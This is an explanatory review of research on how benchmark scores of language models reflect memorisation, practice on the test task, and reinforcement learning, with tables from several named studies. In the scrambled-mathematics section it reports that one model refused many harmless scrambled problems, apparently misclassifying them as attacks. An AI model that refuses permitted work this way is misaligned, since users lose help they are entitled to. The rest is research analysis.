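The paraphrases barely lowered GPT-5's score, which suggests that the score did not depend on the exact wording. The larger drops are harder to interpret because of how Singh and colleagues chose the rewrites. They first had three older models attempt each one. They kept a rewrite that all three solved only if its wording was moderately similar to the original's, but applied no such condition to rewrites that at least one model failed. This favours hard rewrites. When they discarded every rewrite that all three models solved, the average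 drop rose to about 28%.

Some rewrites also add a step to the calculation. In one version of a shopping problem, a customer with $1,100 spends all but $11. In another, the customer has 1% of the money left, so the model must first work out that 1% of $1,100 is $11. The rest of the calculation is the same. Other rewrites make problems easier by removing an ambiguity, such as the number of working weeks in April.

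Some evidence also points to memorisation. A few faulty rewrites had changed the numbers in the problem, yet models still gave the original answer. The drop in scores also seemed to depend on the benchmark's age. New versions of tasks from a 2022 collection lowered scores by about 5%, while new versions of tasks from a dataset released in November 2025 caused no drop. Memorisation of the older material could explain this difference, but the two benchmarks also test quite different skills.

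*MemoReason* (2026) better separates memory from difficulty. It replaced the names in documents with invented ones and asked nine models to reason about the contents. All nine did significantly worse on questions whose answers changed with the names, but only three did on questions whose answers stayed the same, where the changes ranged from a loss of 6.0 points to a gain of 1.5. If invented names only made a document harder to follow, scores should have fallen on both kinds of question. The result suggests that remembered facts interfere when they conflict with the document, or help when they agree with it. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports a similar failure in eleven leading models, which often repeated reasoning that fitted the original versions of well-known logic puzzles after the puzzles had been minimally changed.

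The strongest models can solve difficult mathematics problems almost as well when the text is scrambled in unusual ways. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) used 13 methods to scramble problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The methods included reversing the words and writing the text into a grid in a zigzag, and the prompt explained how to undo the scrambling. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 47% for Qwen3-30B and 53% for Nemotron-7B, two much smaller models with public weights.

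Unscrambling is an extra task in which one mistake can ruin the rest, so the weaker models' losses do not show that they had memorised the problems. A steady score is more informative, because it means the model could unscramble an unfamiliar layout and still solve the problem. However, the model could have trained on the problem itself, which becomes familiar again once the text is in order. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but mainly because it refused to answer many of the scrambled prompts. Golikov and colleagues suspect its safety filters misclassified them as attacks.

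### Unfamiliar programming languages

Moving a problem into a programming language with strange rules changes it far more than rewriting the story in a word problem does. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) sets 80 short programming problems in five languages that people invented as jokes or curiosities. One of them, Brainfuck, has eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change their contents. The code-sharing site GitHub has about 340 times as many public projects in Python as in Brainfuck, and more than 60,000 times as many as in the rarest of the five. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python or JavaScript. In the unfamiliar languages, even with documentation, no model solved more than 11.2%.

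Sharma and Chopra took this as evidence that the models fail outside their training distribution. But these languages are awkward by design, and the models had little chance to experiment. Three months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave models a workspace where they could save files and run code as often as they liked. The models could submit each solution up to three times for checking against hidden tests. GPT-5.4 averaged 99.7% on four of the five languages. The team left out the fifth because its programs ran too slowly.

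GPT-5.4's results on Brainfuck depended heavily on the test conditions. In the original study, it solved 2.5% of the problems from the documentation alone, and 6.2% when it could revise its program up to five times after seeing the errors. In the workspace, it solved 36% when it had to write Brainfuck directly. When the team lifted that restriction, it wrote Python programs that produced the Brainfuck code, and solved 98.8%. Nobody had suggested this method in the prompt.

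The higher score therefore reflects both adaptation and coverage. GPT-5.4 worked out during the test how to handle an unfamiliar language, but it did this by turning the task into one in Python, which it had practiced extensively. Weaker models could not do the same from a description of the method. Written advice did not raise Claude Sonnet 4.6's score above 12 of 80 Brainfuck problems, but a small library of ready-made Python helpers, which contained no solutions, raised it to 64.

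These tests also separated models that score similarly on an ordinary benchmark. Six models were within 6.6 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified, but their averages across the four languages ranged from 11.3% to 99.7%. With 80 problems per language, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so chance cannot explain the range. The models ran in different harnesses, though two models performed similarly when Sharma and colleagues repeated part of the test in another harness.

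### A security benchmark with recent items

OpenAI's own tests show the largest recent drop in scores on fresh items. Its September 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes scores on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit known software vulnerabilities. OpenAI was concerned that models might have already seen the older vulnerabilities, so it built a second version using ones from June to August 2026.

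| Model | ExploitBench | June–August 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |

The newer version has only 20 items, so Astra's 39% has a standard error of about 11 points, which is far too small to explain a drop of 61 points. Difficulty could explain much of the drop, however. OpenAI notes that some of the 20 vulnerabilities may be impossible to exploit under the test's conditions, so the highest possible score may be below 100%. If half were impossible, 39% would be 78% of the maximum. Sol's score was also low partly because the test limited its number of turns. It reached 11.5% in a run that hit fewer limits.

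The difference between the two models is easier to interpret than the drop, because both were tested on the same items. Astra led Sol by 21.5 points on the original benchmark and 27.5 on the newer one, using Sol's higher score. If Astra had improved on Sol only by learning more old vulnerabilities, its lead should have disappeared on the recent ones. The lead on the newer version is about two standard errors, and the 100% ceiling limits the lead on the original.

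### How far practice on one problem carries

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Generalization Spectrum*, arranged test problems at increasing distances from particular training examples, whereas each comparison so far has used two versions of a test, one familiar and one changed. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, on 64 programming competition problems and tested it on four further sets of 64. The first set requires the same solutions in C++ instead of Python. The second gives each problem a new story but keeps the underlying task, like the semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data. The third has different problems that need the same type of algorithm, and the fourth has unrelated competition problems.

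Some training methods teach a model the practised problems faster than others, so the team compared versions of the model that each solved about 60% of them. They also tested the model without training it, putting the relevant practice problem and its solution in the prompt instead. The table shows the percentage solved.

| Test problems | Untrained | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Solved example in prompt |
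|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practised problem | 26 | 61 | 60 | 65 |
| Same problem in C++ | 24 | 41 | 54 | 57 |
| New story, same task | 29 | 31 | 38 | 63 |
| Same type of algorithm | 24 | 19 | 33 | 17 |
| Unrelated problem | 22 | 22 | 35 | 10 |

The more distant problems also have higher difficulty ratings, so each score is best compared with the untrained model's score in the same row, rather than with other scores in its column. Supervised fine-tuning added 35 points on the practised problems, 17 in C++ and only 2 with a new story. The model had learned to choose the right kind of algorithm on the practised problems, but with a new story it chose wrongly almost as often as before training, apparently because it had learned to recognise the wording.

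Reinforcement learning still added about 10 points on problems with a new story and 13 on unrelated problems. The 13-point gain is less certain, because the methods scored about the same on the two most distant sets when Zhang, Cheng and colleagues used 256 practice problems or a different model. Each score in the table also has a standard error of about 5 points, although comparisons between methods on the same problems are somewhat more precise.

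A solved example in the prompt helped greatly when its underlying task was the same as the new problem's, but hurt otherwise, perhaps because the model tried to follow a solution that did not fit. With only the example's code, the model scored 64% on new-story problems. Adding pseudocode and an explanation of how the example related to the new problem raised that score to 80%, but made no clear difference on problems that shared only a type of algorithm with the example.

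### Whether one shifted test predicts another

A model that handles one kind of change may fail on another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) examined this for natural language inference, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. They fine-tuned models from the OPT and OLMo2 families on 32, 64 or 128 examples from one dataset and tested them on seven other datasets during fine-tuning.

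Scores on the seven tests tend to rise together simply because the model gets better at the task. To remove this effect, the team predicted the score on each test from the score on the training dataset's own test, and kept the remainder:

remainder = actual score − predicted score

They then calculated the correlation between the remainders for each pair of tests. If the model had a general ability to handle unfamiliar data that developed separately from its skill on the training dataset, these correlations should be mostly positive. Instead, the correlations followed no steady pattern. Two tests could be positively correlated for one model and negatively for another, and larger models were no more consistent.

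The scores vary in the same way. After training on 128 examples from one dataset, the largest OPT model scored 86.0% on a closely related test but 49.7% on PAWS. PAWS uses pairs of sentences with very similar wording, and guessing would score 50%. The largest OLMo2 model scored 69.6% on PAWS but 60.7% on a test built from science questions, where OPT scored 76.8%. Using only one of these tests would lead to the wrong conclusion about which model generalises better.

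Boglioni and colleagues studied a single task and models with at most 32 billion parameters, all older than those that now solve Brainfuck problems through Python. They also calculated correlations within each model over the course of its fine-tuning, so the results do not show whether a model that is more robust than others on one test is also more robust on the rest.

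## Practice on the kind of task being tested

A model can do better on a benchmark without training on its items or copies of them if it has practised the same kind of task. Suppose a test asks how many goats a farmer has if his 30 hens and goats have 86 legs in total, and the model must reply with the letter of one of four options, A. 11, B. 13, C. 15 or D. 17. A base model may be able to work out that there are 13 goats and still fail, because ordinary web text seldom contains a question followed by lettered options and a single letter as the answer. Small models tend to pick "A" whatever the question. Training on a few thousand multiple-choice questions about history or biology could teach the model the format and so raise its score on farm problems, even if the training included no farm problems.

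Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call practice on the kind of task being tested "training on the test task". Some developers do it openly. The Qwen and Olmo 1.7 developers put instructions and answers into the pretraining data, and the StableLM 2 developers rewrote part of theirs to look more like question answering. It also happens indirectly. The Gemma and Llama 3 developers compared mixtures of pretraining data by their benchmark results, which favours data that resembles the benchmarks. In a more recent example, the midtraining data for Olmo 3 includes 10.7 billion tokens of synthetic mathematics and 5 billion of instruction data, although Ettinger and colleagues filtered the mixture to keep evaluation data out.

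Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not regard such practice as cheating, and compare it to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The city is 2,340 metres above sea level, so runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. Practice at answering questions also gives a model a skill its users want, whereas a memorised answer is useful only for one item. Practice becomes a problem when people compare two models that have had different amounts of it and attribute the whole difference in scores to general ability.

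### Older and newer models at equal compute

To find out how much practice matters, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test, and GSM8K, the school word problems. They estimated each model's pretraining compute, the number of arithmetic operations its training took, as six times its parameters times its training tokens. For Llama 2 7B, with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, that gives 8.4 × 10²² operations.

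They split the models at November 2023, because developers' reports began to mention these practices around then, and fitted this equation:

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + error

A is accuracy, C is compute and r is the score from guessing. Because of the max term, accuracy stays at the guessing level until compute passes a threshold c, then rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute, at a rate α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. θ is the average advantage of a newer model over an older one that used the same compute, since every other term is then the same for both. This advantage was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

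The team then gave every model the same practice before testing it again, a procedure now known as train-before-test. The practice was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Older models improved greatly, some from chance level, while newer ones gained little. The newer models' advantage fell to about zero on both benchmarks. The estimate is less precise for GSM8K, where the standard error in a related analysis was 3.2 points, compared with 0.9 points for MMLU. A remaining advantage of 6 points on GSM8K would therefore still be compatible with the data.

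Newer models may have beaten older ones because they had more practice on the kind of task being tested. To test this, the team fine-tuned copies of the older models on the practice data. The copies beat the originals by slightly more than the newer models had. Further practice for both the copies and the originals removed the difference. The team also trained a classifier to tell older models from newer ones by their compute and GSM8K score. It was right 73.9% of the time. After the older models were fine-tuned on the practice data, its accuracy fell to 52.5%, barely better than guessing.

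Another experiment changed only the format. In a "cloze" test, the model doesn't see the options. The tester calculates how likely the model is to continue the question with each possible answer, and counts the most likely one as its choice. In this format, newer models had no significant advantage on ARC Challenge (school science) or HellaSwag. They had a large advantage when the same questions came with lettered options, but practice on multiple-choice questions removed it. On MMLU, the advantage disappeared when the questions were changed to the cloze format. Memorised test items should have helped in both formats, so contamination is an unlikely explanation. The newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions but did not necessarily know more.

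These results concern models with equal compute. Scores rose with compute both before and after practice, and nothing in the study suggests that those gains come only from practice. Equal practice did shrink the estimate of how much more developers were getting from the same compute. The study compared the best scores at each level of compute for models from before and after November 2023, and the area between the two curves was six times smaller after equal practice. Rankings also changed. On GSM8K, models moved by an average of 7.7 places out of 56, and one moved by 21.

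On five harder benchmarks, practice did not always remove the newer models' advantage. The advantage vanished on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on MuSR, the murder mysteries. People had considered both unlikely to be contaminated, since access to GPQA's questions was restricted and MuSR was recent. On BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks, the advantage fell by 40% and was no longer significant. It remained significant on MMLU Pro, where it fell by only 19%, and on the hardest problems in MATH, where it fell by 33%.

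Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that the practice data did not suit these two tests. MMLU Pro has ten options per question, while most of the practice questions had four. When they reduced MMLU Pro to four options, newer models' remaining advantage fell from 2.4 to 1.6 points and was no longer statistically significant. The drop is small, so newer models may still be somewhat better at these tasks for other reasons.

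### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

On some benchmarks, small models do no better than guessing, and scores start to climb steeply once compute passes a threshold (c in the equation above). Researchers call this emergence, and it matters because an ability that appears without warning is hard to plan for.

Before practice, the older models' MMLU scores began to rise at about 10²² operations of training compute, roughly the amount used for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. After 64,000 practice examples, they began to rise at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, one seventeenth as much and near the amount used for the 410-million-parameter Pythia. Practice also made accuracy easier to predict from compute. A straight line against the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variation in accuracy before practice and 95% after it. The pattern on GSM8K was similar.

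An earlier explanation of emergence was that all-or-nothing scoring can hide gradual improvement. That does not explain the jump on MMLU, which remained when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used the Brier score, a measure based on the probability the model gives each answer. In the cloze format, however, scores rose smoothly. Most likely, small models already had some of the knowledge MMLU tests but lacked the skill of answering with a letter. Practice does not help every ability this much, and the study covered only a few benchmarks.

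### Whether benchmarks agree after equal practice

If differences in practice distort scores, they should also make benchmarks rank the same models differently, since one model may have practised for a science test and another for a grammar test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) examined this in *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, using 24 benchmarks and 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model separately on up to 50,000 training examples from each benchmark, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models.

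They measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) ÷ all pairs

τ measures how closely two benchmarks agree on the order of the 1,830 possible pairs of the 61 models. It is 1 if they put every pair in the same order, and about 0 if their rankings are unrelated. Before practice, the average τ between two benchmarks was 0.52, which means they agreed on about 76% of pairs of models. After practice, it was 0.76, or 88% of pairs. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 combinations of benchmarks. NQ-Open, which asks factual questions without answer options, was an outlier before practice, but its average τ rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

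Practice also reduced the number of dimensions needed to describe the scores. Zhang and colleagues applied principal component analysis to each model's scores across the benchmarks. This method finds the weighted combination of benchmarks that captures the most variation between models, then further combinations that each capture the most of what remains. The first component accounted for 70% of the variation before practice and 86% after it, while the second fell from 13% to 7%. Among the Qwen models alone, the first component accounted for 93%. Models with more pretraining compute scored higher on the first component. Psychologists use related methods to find a general factor in human test scores, but a single dimension here need not be an ability in the same sense.

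Zhang and colleagues conclude that the other dimensions may largely reflect unequal exposure to the tasks. Intensive fine-tuning may instead hide real differences in what models are good at. One of their checks provides evidence against the idea that fine-tuning creates the agreement. They measured how well each base model predicted text written in 2025, which none of the models could have trained on. The models' ranking on this measure before any practice agreed well with their benchmark rankings after practice, with an average τ of 0.78.

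However, much of the agreement comes from comparing models of very different sizes. The smallest had 70 million parameters, and almost any test will rank it below one with 14 billion. Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the average τ was 0.19 before practice and only 0.28 after it, when two benchmarks agreed on the order of about 64% of pairs. Among models with 9 to 10 billion, it rose from 0.15 to 0.43. Models of similar size are closer in ability, so chance affects their order more, but people choosing a model usually need to compare models of similar size.

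The choice of benchmarks may also have contributed to the result. The team excluded five benchmarks on which more than a fifth of the models did not improve with practice. They also excluded PAWS, because its ranking of the models before practice conflicted with those of nearly all the other benchmarks. They attributed the PAWS result to an unusual prompt.

### Pretraining data chosen to match benchmarks

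The studies so far removed differences in practice after the fact. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), by researchers at Apple, did the opposite and built the match into pretraining. Chung and Kim had selected documents by their vocabulary. The Apple team used embeddings, in four steps:

1. Convert the training examples of ten benchmarks, and a sample of 10 million web documents, into vectors.
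2. Let each benchmark example rank the documents by similarity, and score each document by the best rank it gets from any example.
3. Train a fast classifier to recognise documents in the top 10%, and run it over the whole corpus.
4. Pretrain on the best-scoring documents, which together make up 10% of the tokens.

A study of more than 500 models measured the benefit. To reach the same performance on ten benchmarks, models trained on matched documents needed 35% to 55% of the compute used by models trained with the best existing filters, and about 21% of the compute used by models trained on unfiltered text. The difference looks smaller in benchmark scores. At 7 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the average score was 63.3% without a filter, 64.8% with a standard filter and 66.5% with matched documents.

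The researchers also selected documents for one benchmark at a time. The table shows the percentage accuracy of models with 7 billion parameters trained on 140 billion tokens. TriviaQA consists of trivia questions, and WinoGrande asks which of two nouns fits a gap in a sentence.

| Documents selected for | HellaSwag | MMLU | TriviaQA | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 61.5 | 28.7 | 15.6 | 69.0 |
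| MMLU | 50.8 | 53.0 | 25.3 | 69.7 |
| TriviaQA | 50.4 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 65.7 |
| WinoGrande | 59.8 | 27.7 | 21.7 | 72.2 |
| All ten benchmarks | 59.9 | 48.9 | 40.4 | 71.0 |

Each model did best on the benchmark its documents were selected for. The differences are largest on tests that require particular facts. With the same amount of training, models scored 48.8% or 15.6% on TriviaQA, depending on which documents they were trained on. On WinoGrande, the choice of documents changed the score by less than 7 points.

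Matching the training data to the original ten benchmarks lowered scores on others. The model trained on 1.4 trillion matched tokens gained 1.7 points on those ten over the standard filter, but it averaged 44.2% on 39 other benchmarks, compared with 46.3% for the standard filter. When the team selected documents for the 39 instead, the model scored 65.0% on the original ten, about the same as with the standard filter. Preparing for many different benchmarks therefore did not lower scores on tests outside the set. In smaller experiments, scores on tests outside the set stayed flat as the number of targeted benchmarks rose from one to five, then improved steadily as the team added more.

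Test items in the documents do not seem to explain the gains. Removing passages that shared word sequences with the tests lowered the average score by only 0.2 points, and even the best-matching documents had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 to a benchmark example. As with Olmo 3, a search for shared words would miss most paraphrases. The researchers did not check whether the advantage lasts through post-training. Giving the models equal practice on the test task might remove some of the advantage, since Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that models trained on "high-quality" pretraining data often score well because that data contains more of the test task.

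Narrow selection also helps less as scale increases. The best share of the corpus to keep was about 3% at 10²⁰ operations, and the team projects about 30% at 10²³. Large models gain more from variety, so these results probably overstate how much narrow selection could help the largest models.

### What equal practice measures

Zhang and colleagues distinguish a model's performance as released from its potential, which is its performance after preparation. Potential is the right thing to compare when choosing a model to fine-tune for a particular job. It doesn't show how well a model handles an unfamiliar task, because the model has by then trained on 50,000 examples of the kind of task being tested.

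So much practice can also hide differences in how fast models learn. The two puzzle models both score 80, although one needed only ten practice puzzles to get there and the other needed thousands. If a tester gives each of them another 50,000 puzzles, both may reach 90, and their scores will not show this difference. The older and newer models might likewise differ in how much they learn from a handful of examples, even though they perform equally well after 100,000. Zhang and colleagues also tried putting just five solved examples in the prompt, and the average τ rose only from 0.52 to 0.61. They consider this a weaker form of preparation. They did not examine which models improved most with the five examples, which would be closer to a test of adaptation.

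The result also depends on which practice data is used. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, varied by more than 16% depending on the dataset, which is as large as many of the gaps between models that equal practice is supposed to explain. For some benchmarks, suitable practice data may not exist. AIME, the school competition, has no official training set, and the practice questions supplied with MMLU mostly test reading comprehension.

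Wang and Heckel propose a method that avoids separate practice data. It first uses reinforcement learning to train the model on a single problem with a known answer. It then trains the model on the benchmark's own questions without their answers, rewarding whichever answer the model gives most often over many attempts. Changing the first problem altered accuracy on MATH500 by less than 1%. When the researchers trained models on only half of the questions, the models scored almost as well on the other half, so the gain was not specific to the practised questions. Wang and Heckel used the method mainly to compare reasoning models with the base models behind them.

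The same practice may affect models differently. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned versions of OLMo-1B saved at different points in pretraining. The base model kept improving with more pretraining, but after instruction tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the version trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on science questions. They found that longer pretraining made the model more sensitive to later changes in its weights, so the same fine-tuning erased more of what it had learned. They did not observe the drop in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

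Newer models usually train on more tokens for their size, so fine-tuning could lower their scores and make older models appear to catch up. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that their usual settings did lower the scores of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and several other newer models, and they had to reduce the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights. To check whether the settings explained their result on MMLU, they chose the best of five learning rates for each newer model and left the older models' settings unchanged. The newer models' advantage was still only half a point.

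This requires permission to train the model, which many commercial providers do not readily give. Zhang and colleagues argue that the provider is at fault in such cases, and that developers should make models easy to fine-tune. Even with public weights, fine-tuning takes considerable computation. The 56 models took about 10,000 hours on high-end processors, though none had more than 70 billion parameters.

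## Whether reinforcement learning carries over to untrained tasks

Since late 2024, much of the rise in mathematics and programming scores has come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer. This training might teach general methods, such as checking one's work or splitting a problem into parts, in which case a model trained on mathematics should also get better at planning or reading contracts. If the training improves only the domain it covers, developers would have to buy or build training environments for each new kind of work, and higher scores on many benchmarks would mostly reflect wider coverage.

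Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new, even within the trained domain, or only makes it do reliably what it already did occasionally.

### What many attempts reveal

To find out what a model can do occasionally, researchers let it attempt each problem many times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then:

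pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98^100) of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. A benchmark's pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, averaged over its problems, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems in 20% of attempts, so its pass@1 is 20% and its pass@100 is practically 100%. After training, it always solves 60 of the problems and never solves the other 40, so both figures are 60%. The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants a single answer, but it can no longer solve 40 problems that the base model could solve given enough attempts.

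*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a milder form of this pattern. It compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, and also tested pairs of models on programming and on mathematics problems with images. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem (pass@1), but the base models overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9% at 128 attempts. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

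A model given enough attempts can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The pattern was the same on programming tests, which lucky guesses almost never pass. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests it could have written them, although this check used only two problems.

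Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning makes models better at finding solutions they could already reach, without adding fundamentally new reasoning. A smaller experiment in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) fits this view. It covered 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model answered wrongly before training and correctly afterwards. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, and its success rate on a single attempt was 23.5%.

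### Replies to Yue and colleagues

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@k falls but argue that the model may still be learning to solve some new problems. During training, a model typically attempts each problem eight times. If one attempt succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and pass@256 is 1 − (7/8)^256, which is practically 1. More training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it still pushes the model towards its most common solutions and away from rarer ones. Most training is on problems like this, so the resulting losses in pass@256 can outweigh the gains from newly solved problems.

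In one run, extending training from 5 passes through the data to 20 raised average pass@1 on two benchmarks from 37.3% to only 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but more problems changed from solved to unsolved. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. But 256 failures do not prove that the base model could not solve a problem, because a model that succeeds in 0.2% of attempts will fail 256 times in a row about 60% of the time.

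Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, extended the comparison to 1,024 attempts per problem. They trained one version of Qwen3-14B on 48,000 mathematics problems and a second version with 5,000 coding problems added. The table shows pass@1 and pass@1024 in per cent. CodeContests contains programming competition problems, and BoxNet is a planning puzzle.

| Benchmark | Base model | Trained on mathematics | Trained on mathematics and code |
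|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0 / 97.8 | 87.1 / 96.6 | 88.1 / 95.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 / 90.0 | 33.5 / 83.3 | 44.4 / 86.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0 / 76.7 | 24.0 / 83.3 | 31.2 / 90.0 |
| CodeContests | 19.7 / 63.1 | 25.8 / 63.7 | 31.6 / 60.5 |
| BoxNet | 3.8 / 34.0 | 9.9 / 51.0 | 11.2 / 67.0 |

Pass@1 rose on every benchmark, but pass@1024 rose on some and fell on others. Most of the differences at 1,024 attempts are small. Each AIME has 30 problems, so the fall from 90.0% to 83.3% is a difference of two problems. AIME answers are also whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. The large gains are on BoxNet, which is neither mathematics nor coding, so the training extended what the model could solve on a task it had not practised.

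A higher pass@k on puzzles after mathematics training need not mean the model learned a new strategy. Suppose the base model tries the right approach to a puzzle in one attempt out of 2,000, and the approach always works. Its pass@1024, the chance that at least one of 1,024 attempts succeeds, is about 40%. If mathematics training makes that approach ten times as common, pass@1024 rises above 99%. Cheng and colleagues proved, in a simplified model of training, that shifts of this kind can raise or lower pass@k. The result depends mainly on problems whose success rate is near 1/k.

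They also sorted solutions to 240 questions by strategy, using 16 attempts from each model. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 before training to 2.66 after. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 attempts at that question. On one programming question, the base model compared pairs of positions directly every time, while the trained model used binary search in 11 of its 16 solutions. However, 16 attempts are a small sample, and a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from all of them in 44% of cases.

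### Skills the base model lacked

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) give the strongest evidence that reinforcement learning can add a skill. They adapted *Manufactoria*, a 2010 browser game about factories that sort robots, into puzzles in a programming language they invented. Qwen3-4B-Instruct made 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles in one family. All 12,800 attempts failed, so its average success rate was almost certainly below 0.03%.

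Training that rewarded only complete solutions made no progress because no attempt earned the reward. Sun and colleagues therefore began by giving partial credit for each test a program passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps after the switch, the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, and then its success rate suddenly climbed to nearly 100%.

The model had trained on 742 puzzles from the same family, so this is evidence that it learned a new skill rather than transferred one to a different task. The team tested transfer with programs that simulate bouncing balls. Trained models handled harder versions of familiar simulations and combinations of skills they had practised separately. They remained weak on problems that required a different kind of insight, for example that certain starting conditions make a ball's path repeat.

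Longer training may also matter. Sun and colleagues cite ProRL, an earlier study of prolonged reinforcement learning, which found that trained models could exceed their base model's abilities on letter-grid puzzles, where the base model had done poorly. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how language models work, describes a theory that would reconcile the findings. In this theory, training first strengthens solutions that already earn rewards, which narrows the range of problems the model can solve. Later, it strengthens good solutions that were initially rare, which widens the range again.

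### Giving the base model equal alignment

If reinforcement learning mostly elicits abilities a base model already has, a brief round of it should bring the base model's performance close to that of its extensively trained versions. Wang and Heckel tested this with their two-stage method from the previous section, which trains the model first on one solved problem and then on the benchmark's questions, treating the model's own most common answers as correct.

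In published results, models fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math-7B outscored it by an average of 27 points. After every model received the same alignment, this lead almost disappeared, and the base model outscored several of the fine-tuned ones. The pattern was similar for the 1.5-billion-parameter version. After alignment, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 0.6% to 40.5% on MATH500, and its fine-tuned version's lead fell from 49.4 points to 5.75.

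Wang and Heckel attribute most of the original gap to familiarity with the task. But their alignment is itself reinforcement learning on mathematics, so the comparison can't fully separate learning the format from learning to reason. The second-stage reward supports their interpretation because it gives no information about which answers are correct, so the model has little opportunity to learn mathematics it could not already do. The first stage supplies only one correct answer, but it can be essential. Without that stage, a small Qwen model ended up diagnosing appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses on a medical benchmark.

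DeepSeek-R1-Distill kept its lead after alignment. Its developers had trained it by distillation, using reasoning written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Yue and colleagues had likewise found that the distilled model beat its base model at every k, whereas a version trained by reinforcement learning did not. A model can apparently learn methods from a stronger model's solutions that it would rarely or never find through its own attempts.

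### Results that rest on contaminated tests

Some early findings about reinforcement learning looked too good to be true. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reported significant gains in mathematics from training on a single problem, and took this as evidence that base models can already reason well. Other researchers reported gains with hardly any valid feedback. In one case, rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B for putting its answer in a box, whether the answer was right or wrong, raised its MATH-500 score by 13.8 points, about half as much as rewarding correct answers did.

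*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) observed that such results came mainly from Qwen2.5 models and seldom held for Llama. The paper attributed the difference to contamination, since Qwen2.5 had probably seen MATH-500, AIME and AMC, another school competition, during pretraining. A reward that carries no information about correctness can still raise the score if it leads the model to recall answers more often. To avoid contamination, the study generated new arithmetic problems of any desired length. On these, accurate rewards produced steady improvement beyond what the base model could do, while random and incorrect rewards did not help.

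*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also found that valid feedback matters. Training on random answers made a model perform well below its base version. Correct training data expanded the set of problems the model could solve when given many attempts, while faulty data shrank it.

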